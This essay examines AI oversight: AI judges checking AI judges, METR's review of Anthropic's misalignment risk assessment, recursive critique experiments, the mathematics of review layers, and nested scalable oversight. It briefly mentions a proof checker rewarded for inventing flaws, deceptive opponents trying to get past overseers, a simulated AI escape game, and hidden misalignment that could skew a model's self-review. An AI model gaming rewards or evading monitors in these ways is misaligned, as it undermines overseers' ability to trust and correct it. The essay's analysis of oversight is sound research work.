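The calculation about step 3 showed that a second judge's objection can be worthless if both judges make the same errors. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that AI judges often agree because they prefer the same surface features, and that giving them the same rubric structure can artificially raise their agreement. Adding a third or fourth model with the same preference would make the verdict look better supported without making it more likely to be right.

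To measure how often a meta-judge approves wrong verdicts, a team needs cases where people have established that the first judge was wrong. The meta-judge's overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because a meta-judge that approves everything will score well if the first judge is usually right. The team can also run swap tests, exchanging the names of two judges or attaching the longer explanation to the other verdict, to see whether the meta-judge then favors a different verdict.

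### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The AI company Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other things, the risk that the company's own models could cause a catastrophe because of misalignment, meaning that they act on goals their developers didn't intend. The report includes a review of this assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Such a review might catch gaps in the argument, but if Claude had a hidden form of misalignment, that could affect the review too.

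People outside the company also examined the assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. This is a fairly clear case of nested judgement, because Anthropic uses monitoring to assess what its models do and assesses that monitoring in its report, which METR then assessed in its review.

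The report already had much of the structure that an argument map would provide. It makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, including one that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support that one, each with its own stated likelihood. A separate appendix describes the monitoring.

METR's reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, but the public has only a redacted version. A reader of the public version could map all eight claims correctly and still be unable to check anything that rests on the redacted parts.

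The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal report, so the reviewers depended on what Anthropic chose to include. Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change during the company's check.

METR got more access for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and extensive other data. It again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and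 researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Readers of that assessment have less evidence than METR did, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the missing evidence, but they can see from the table which conclusions they have to take on trust.

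## Does judging a critique of a critique stay manageable?

METR's reviewers assessed Anthropic's assessment of its own monitoring, and somebody else could now assess METR's review. Such layers take little effort to add with AI models, since one model can criticise an answer, another can criticise the critique, and so on. A person at the top still has to make a decision, and it isn't obvious whether each layer makes that easier or harder.

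Judging might get easier with each level of critique, because many tasks are easier to check than to do. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes much less time than completing one. Writing a critique is also a task, so checking a critique might be easier than writing one, and checking that check might be easier still. In 2025, researchers tested this idea on people and AI models under the name *recursive self-critiquing*.

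### Three orders of critique

The experiment with people had 32 participants and used 64 multiple-choice exam questions for each task. The tasks included mathematics and reading questions in Chinese and English. At the lowest level, people answered a question and explained their reasoning. To write a first-order critique, a person read the question and two of these answers. Second-order critics also read two first-order critiques, and third-order critics read all of this plus two second-order critiques. Critics also chose an option and gave their reasons, and they could reject both of the views they had just read.

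On mathematics questions, people who answered on their own were right 66.29 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.50 per cent with first-order critiques, 90.62 per cent with second-order ones and 93.75 per cent with third-order ones. The increase from second-order to third-order critiques amounts to two questions out of 64.

The researchers then replaced the lower levels with AI. A language model answered each question, criticised its own answers and criticised those critiques, while people judged only the latest layer. There were four settings, which combined two subjects (mathematics and English) with a smaller and a larger version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, now an old model. These are the results for English:

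| What the person did | Person right, smaller model | AI output they judged | Person right, larger model | AI output they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered alone | 34.4% | – | 34.4% | – |
| Judged the AI's answers | 59.4% | 52.3% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| Judged its critiques | 67.2% | 61.7% | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| Judged its critiques of critiques | 64.1% | 64.8% | 71.9% | 68.0% |

People who got only a third of the questions right on their own could still improve somewhat on a model that got half of them right. The table has two exceptions to the researchers' claim that people consistently did better than the AI output they were judging, and most of the differences are small. With the larger model, people were ahead by one question, then behind by one, then ahead by two or three.

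Accuracy did not keep rising with each order either, and it fell from second-order to third-order critiques in three of the four settings. In mathematics with the larger model, for example, it fell from 70.3 to 65.6 per cent. These falls are weak evidence that third-order critiques are harder, because the differences in English and in mathematics with the larger model were only two or three questions each. With 64 questions, the standard error of a score near 65 per cent is about six percentage points.

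Time and confidence are a more direct test of whether the task gets easier. In English, people took 22.4 minutes to answer on their own and 17.6 minutes to judge the smaller model's answers, then 18.1 and 16.5 minutes at the next two levels. With the larger model, the three judging tasks took 16.6, 15.5 and 16.9 minutes. Confidence jumped when people had something to judge and hardly changed after that. So judging an answer was easier than producing one, but judging a critique was about as hard as judging an answer. This is still fairly good news for oversight, though less than the researchers hoped for.

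### Right answers and right judgements

The scores measure whether people chose the right option, which people can do without judging the critiques correctly. In an example from the researchers' instructions to participants, a question asks which option does not reflect the value of traditional crafts. The right option mentions medical pottery, but the text mentions only pottery for eating and daily life. The writer of a sample second-order critique finds part of one critic's argument insufficient, but picks the same option as that critic because it is clearly right. This is a sensible way to answer an exam question, but in the dispute about step 3, an overseer who worked like this could approve the right answer while being wrong about which judge had misread the step.

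Accuracy could also rise because people at higher levels saw more opinions. If seven people independently answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 66 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote will be right about 82 per cent of the time without any critiques. The researchers therefore compared critiques with majority votes that took equal effort. A third-order critique builds on two answers, two first-order critiques and two second-order critiques, making seven pieces of work in total. The same effort could produce a vote among seven answers, or a vote among five first-order critiques of two answers.

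The gains over these votes were sometimes tiny. When Qwen2.5 criticised its own work on difficult mathematics questions, third-order critiques were right 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 34.9 per cent for a vote among three second-order critiques and 34.8 per cent for a vote among five first-order ones. When Google's Gemma 2 did the same with graduate-level science questions, the third-order critiques did slightly worse than the vote among first-order ones. A vote among answers did worse than any of these, but the researchers had picked questions the models often got wrong, which makes the answers look worse. They concluded that the AI models of the time struggled with recursive critique.

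We also can't tell from the experiments how much the written record helped, because everyone could reread the question, the answers and the critiques at any time. To measure this, researchers could let one group keep everything on screen while another sees each critique only once. A third group could read extra answers in place of the critiques, which would separate the value of criticism from the value of more opinions.

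### Asking people about the critique itself

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with people, but some later studies did ask people directly whether a critique was right. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had AI judges look for errors in the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. Some of the agents handled customer requests and others wrote code to analyse data. Three data scientists then assessed 1,131 of the judges' critiques:

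| Verdict on the critique | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right place and right reason | 555 | 49% |
| Right place but poor reason | 289 | 26% |
| No error there | 287 | 25% |

A test that checked only whether the judge had found the faulty step would have counted the cases in the middle row as successes. The three data scientists agreed closely on the 15 cases they all assessed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78). People can therefore judge critiques fairly consistently, at least when a critique points to a specific step and they can see what happened next. The AI judges couldn't see that, so the people had an easier job in that respect too.

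The people also assessed only the errors that a judge had flagged, because looking for missed errors would have meant redoing the judge's whole job. Customer-service cases took them about 20 minutes each and coding cases about 30. Skipping this search is much of what makes a second-order judgement easy, but it also means that a team that only reviews critiques won't learn how many errors its judges miss.

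Scientists found it harder to agree about criticisms of research papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, all in fields they knew. They spent 469 hours, about seven minutes per assessment. When two scientists assessed the same criticism, they agreed 85.8 per cent of the time on whether it was correct. But they called most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80 per cent of the time by chance, and kappa was only 0.28. They agreed 59.9 per cent of the time on how much a criticism mattered.

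Kim and colleagues prefer another chance-corrected measure, which is less affected by such lopsided verdicts and gives 0.82. The 85.8 per cent agreement is an encouraging estimate of how often two experts will give the same verdict. However, the experts often disagreed about which criticisms belonged to the wrong minority, so the low kappa is a warning for anyone trying to pick those out.

AI developers also use second-order judgements in training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs and rewarded it for giving each proof the score that human experts gave it. But the model could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving it the right score and inventing the flaws. So they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They say checking reported flaws is easier than finding flaws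 from scratch.

With this extra check in training, the average quality of the proof checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. A study that measures only final answers would miss this improvement, which matters to an overseer who has to act on the checker's reasons. However, the same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy that model.

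### When another reviewer helps

Even if every layer is easy to judge, adding one can make the final verdict worse. Suppose a verdict can only be yes or no, and it is right with probability *a*. A reviewer looks at it and may overturn it. Let *d* be the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right verdicts that the reviewer overturns. After the review, a verdict is right if it was right and survived, or was wrong and got corrected, so accuracy becomes

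*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*, which means that

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the odds that the original verdict was right, so the more accurate the judge, the harder it is to improve its verdicts by review. If the verdict is right 88 per cent of the time, the odds are 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, so the reviewer has to be at least 7.3 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one. The figure rises to 19 at 95 per cent and to 99 at 99 per cent.

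These invented reviewers look at 100 verdicts, of which 88 are right:

| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.05 | 6 of 12 | 4.4 of 88 | 0.896 |
| *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.10 | 6 of 12 | 8.8 of 88 | 0.852 |
| *d* = 0.3, *f* = 0.05 | 3.6 of 12 | 4.4 of 88 | 0.872 |

Only the first reviewer helps. The second catches as many errors, so a team that counts only caught errors might judge the two equally useful.

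*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula in different notation and measures both rates in models that reviewed their own answers. (The questions often had more than two possible answers, so correcting an error also meant finding the right one.) On school mathematics problems, the small model Llama 3 8B corrected 44.9 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.3 per cent of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0 to 78.1 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9 per cent and spoiled 3.2 per cent. Its ratio of *d* to *f* was better, at 7.5 against 5.4, but its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.1 per cent because, starting from a much higher accuracy, it needed a ratio of 14.6 to break even.

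Asking a reviewer to be more critical doesn't necessarily help. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 to look for errors, it corrected slightly more of its wrong answers on these problems (47.9 per cent) but changed 22.3 per cent of its right ones to wrong ones. By the formula, its accuracy would fall from 71 to about 69 per cent. A prompt that encouraged confidence reduced both rates. These models are old, but the same trade-off appears in critics that invent more problems as they find more real ones.

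The formula also helps to interpret apparent evidence that checking is easier than doing. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models solve difficult mathematics problems and then judge each step of their own solutions. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. But a model that marked every step as correct, without reading any, would make those two shares equal. To do better, it only has to flag more wrong steps than right ones, so the result shows that the models could detect some of their errors, but not that they were good at it.

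### More rounds of review

A team could keep adding reviewers with the same two rates, each of whom sees the previous verdict. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that accuracy then approaches a fixed limit. In the notation used here, the limit is

*d*/(*d* + *f*).

The limit doesn't depend on how accurate the original verdicts were. With *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05, the limit is 0.909. Verdicts that start at 0.88 rise to 0.896 after one review, 0.903 after two and 0.906 after three, so most of the benefit comes early. With *f* = 0.10, the limit is 0.833, which is below the 0.88 starting point, so each review makes the verdicts less accurate. Yang and colleagues found that this pattern closely matched what happened when models reviewed their own answers five times.

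The prediction depends on *d* and *f* staying the same and on each reviewer seeing only the latest verdict. In a dispute between AI judges, people usually also see the earlier arguments, which could help them. But errors that survive two reviews are probably harder to spot than unreviewed errors, so *d* may fall with each round. A team would have to measure both rates at each level. The recursive critique study reports only overall accuracy, so we don't know whether people at the higher levels corrected many verdicts and wrongly overturned nearly as many, or changed very few.

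*RecurSE* (2026) describes AI judges that improve by evaluating their own evaluations against a fixed rubric. The system keeps comparing the judges' verdicts with a small set that people have checked, and it stops when agreement starts to fall. People still have to judge some cases correctly without relying on the AI judges, but they don't have to follow every layer of evaluation.

### Errors that every layer shares

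When a reviewer shares blind spots with the previous judge, *d* falls, because *d* depends only on the cases that the previous judge got wrong. In the table of invented reviewers, the last reviewer differs from the first only in correcting 30 per cent of errors instead of 50 per cent, and this difference turns a gain into a loss.

The recursive critique study contains a striking example. The researchers looked at how often an AI model reached the right answer depending on whether the two views it had just read were right:

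| | Both views right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, first order | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 2, third order | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5, first order | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5, third order | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

When both views were wrong, Qwen2.5 almost never recovered. At higher orders of critique, Gemma 2 got much better at keeping right answers but even worse at correcting wrong ones, so it had mostly become more likely to accept the answers it was given. Cases where both views were wrong are probably harder in general, which explains some of this. But the same model had also written every layer, so the critic was usually reading its own mistakes.

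People might do better, since they don't share all of a model's blind spots. But the study can't really show this, because the researchers left out questions the AI had always got wrong. Such questions produce uniform answers, which give a critic nothing to choose between. These may be the most important cases for an overseer, because every layer will agree and nothing will look disputed.

Using several different models reduces the problem but may not remove it. Kim and colleagues used AI reviewers built on models from three companies. When they paired criticisms of the same paper from two different AI reviewers, 21 per cent of the pairs made the same point about the same thing, compared with about 3 per cent for criticisms from two human reviewers. Many of the shared points were correct, so these figures don't measure shared errors, but they do suggest that three AI reviewers bring fewer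 separate perspectives than three people. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* reports signs, from a very small test, that an AI may favour its own critique when it both writes and scrutinises critiques. It recommends giving these jobs to different evaluators.

### A ladder of overseers

*Nested scalable oversight* uses a series of AI systems rather than a stack of critiques of one answer. A weak system that people trust oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that goes well, people trust the stronger system too and use it to oversee one that is stronger still. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of how many steps the series should have.

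They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict who will win. The overseer's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

where *G* is the overseer's rating at this game and *H* is the other system's. With equal ratings, each side wins half the time, and with a lead of 400 points, a player wins ten games out of eleven. Ratings at a particular game depend on general ability, but not always to the same extent for both sides. In some games extra ability mostly helps the overseer, and in others it mostly helps the opponent.

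More steps make each gap smaller and therefore easier to bridge, but every step has to succeed, so one multiplies the chances together. Suppose that the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, that both sides benefit equally from ability, and that the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. These are invented figures, which the formula turns into the following chances of success:

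| Steps | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% |

Four steps are very slightly better than five. Without the 400-point advantage, one step would be best, with about a 1 per cent chance of success. The best number of steps therefore depends on the size of the overseer's advantage.

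To get realistic ratings, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, one of which was debate. The overseer in debate was the judge, who picked a winner after three rounds without access to the source text. On most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no more likely to win. This pattern is promising for oversight, although each set had only 20 questions and on one set more capable judges did little better.

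Debate has an estimated 51.7 per cent chance of success when the system is 400 points above the first overseer. The estimates for the other three games (a social deduction game, finding hidden malicious code and a simulated escape by an AI) range from 9.4 to 13.5 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises this as debate having the highest success rate of the four. But a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, so debate at this gap is less than two percentage points better than guessing. The debate estimate is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart.

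Engels and colleagues measured single games and multiplied the results rather than running several oversight steps in sequence. This assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If an early overseer misses a flaw and the systems above it inherit it, the later steps could fail together. The opponents were also ordinary models instructed to deceive, and a system that deceives without being told to might behave differently.

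The number of steps in this model doesn't measure how many layers a person can follow, because no people took part and the calculation includes nothing like the difficulty that readers had with five levels of belief. For games that strongly favour the overseer, the best number of steps approaches the gap in general ability multiplied by 0.0058, so a gap of 1,500 points calls for about nine steps. Each step would be a separate contest with a different overseer. A person in the first overseer's place would judge only the weakest system on the ladder and would have to trust the other eight steps without seeing them.
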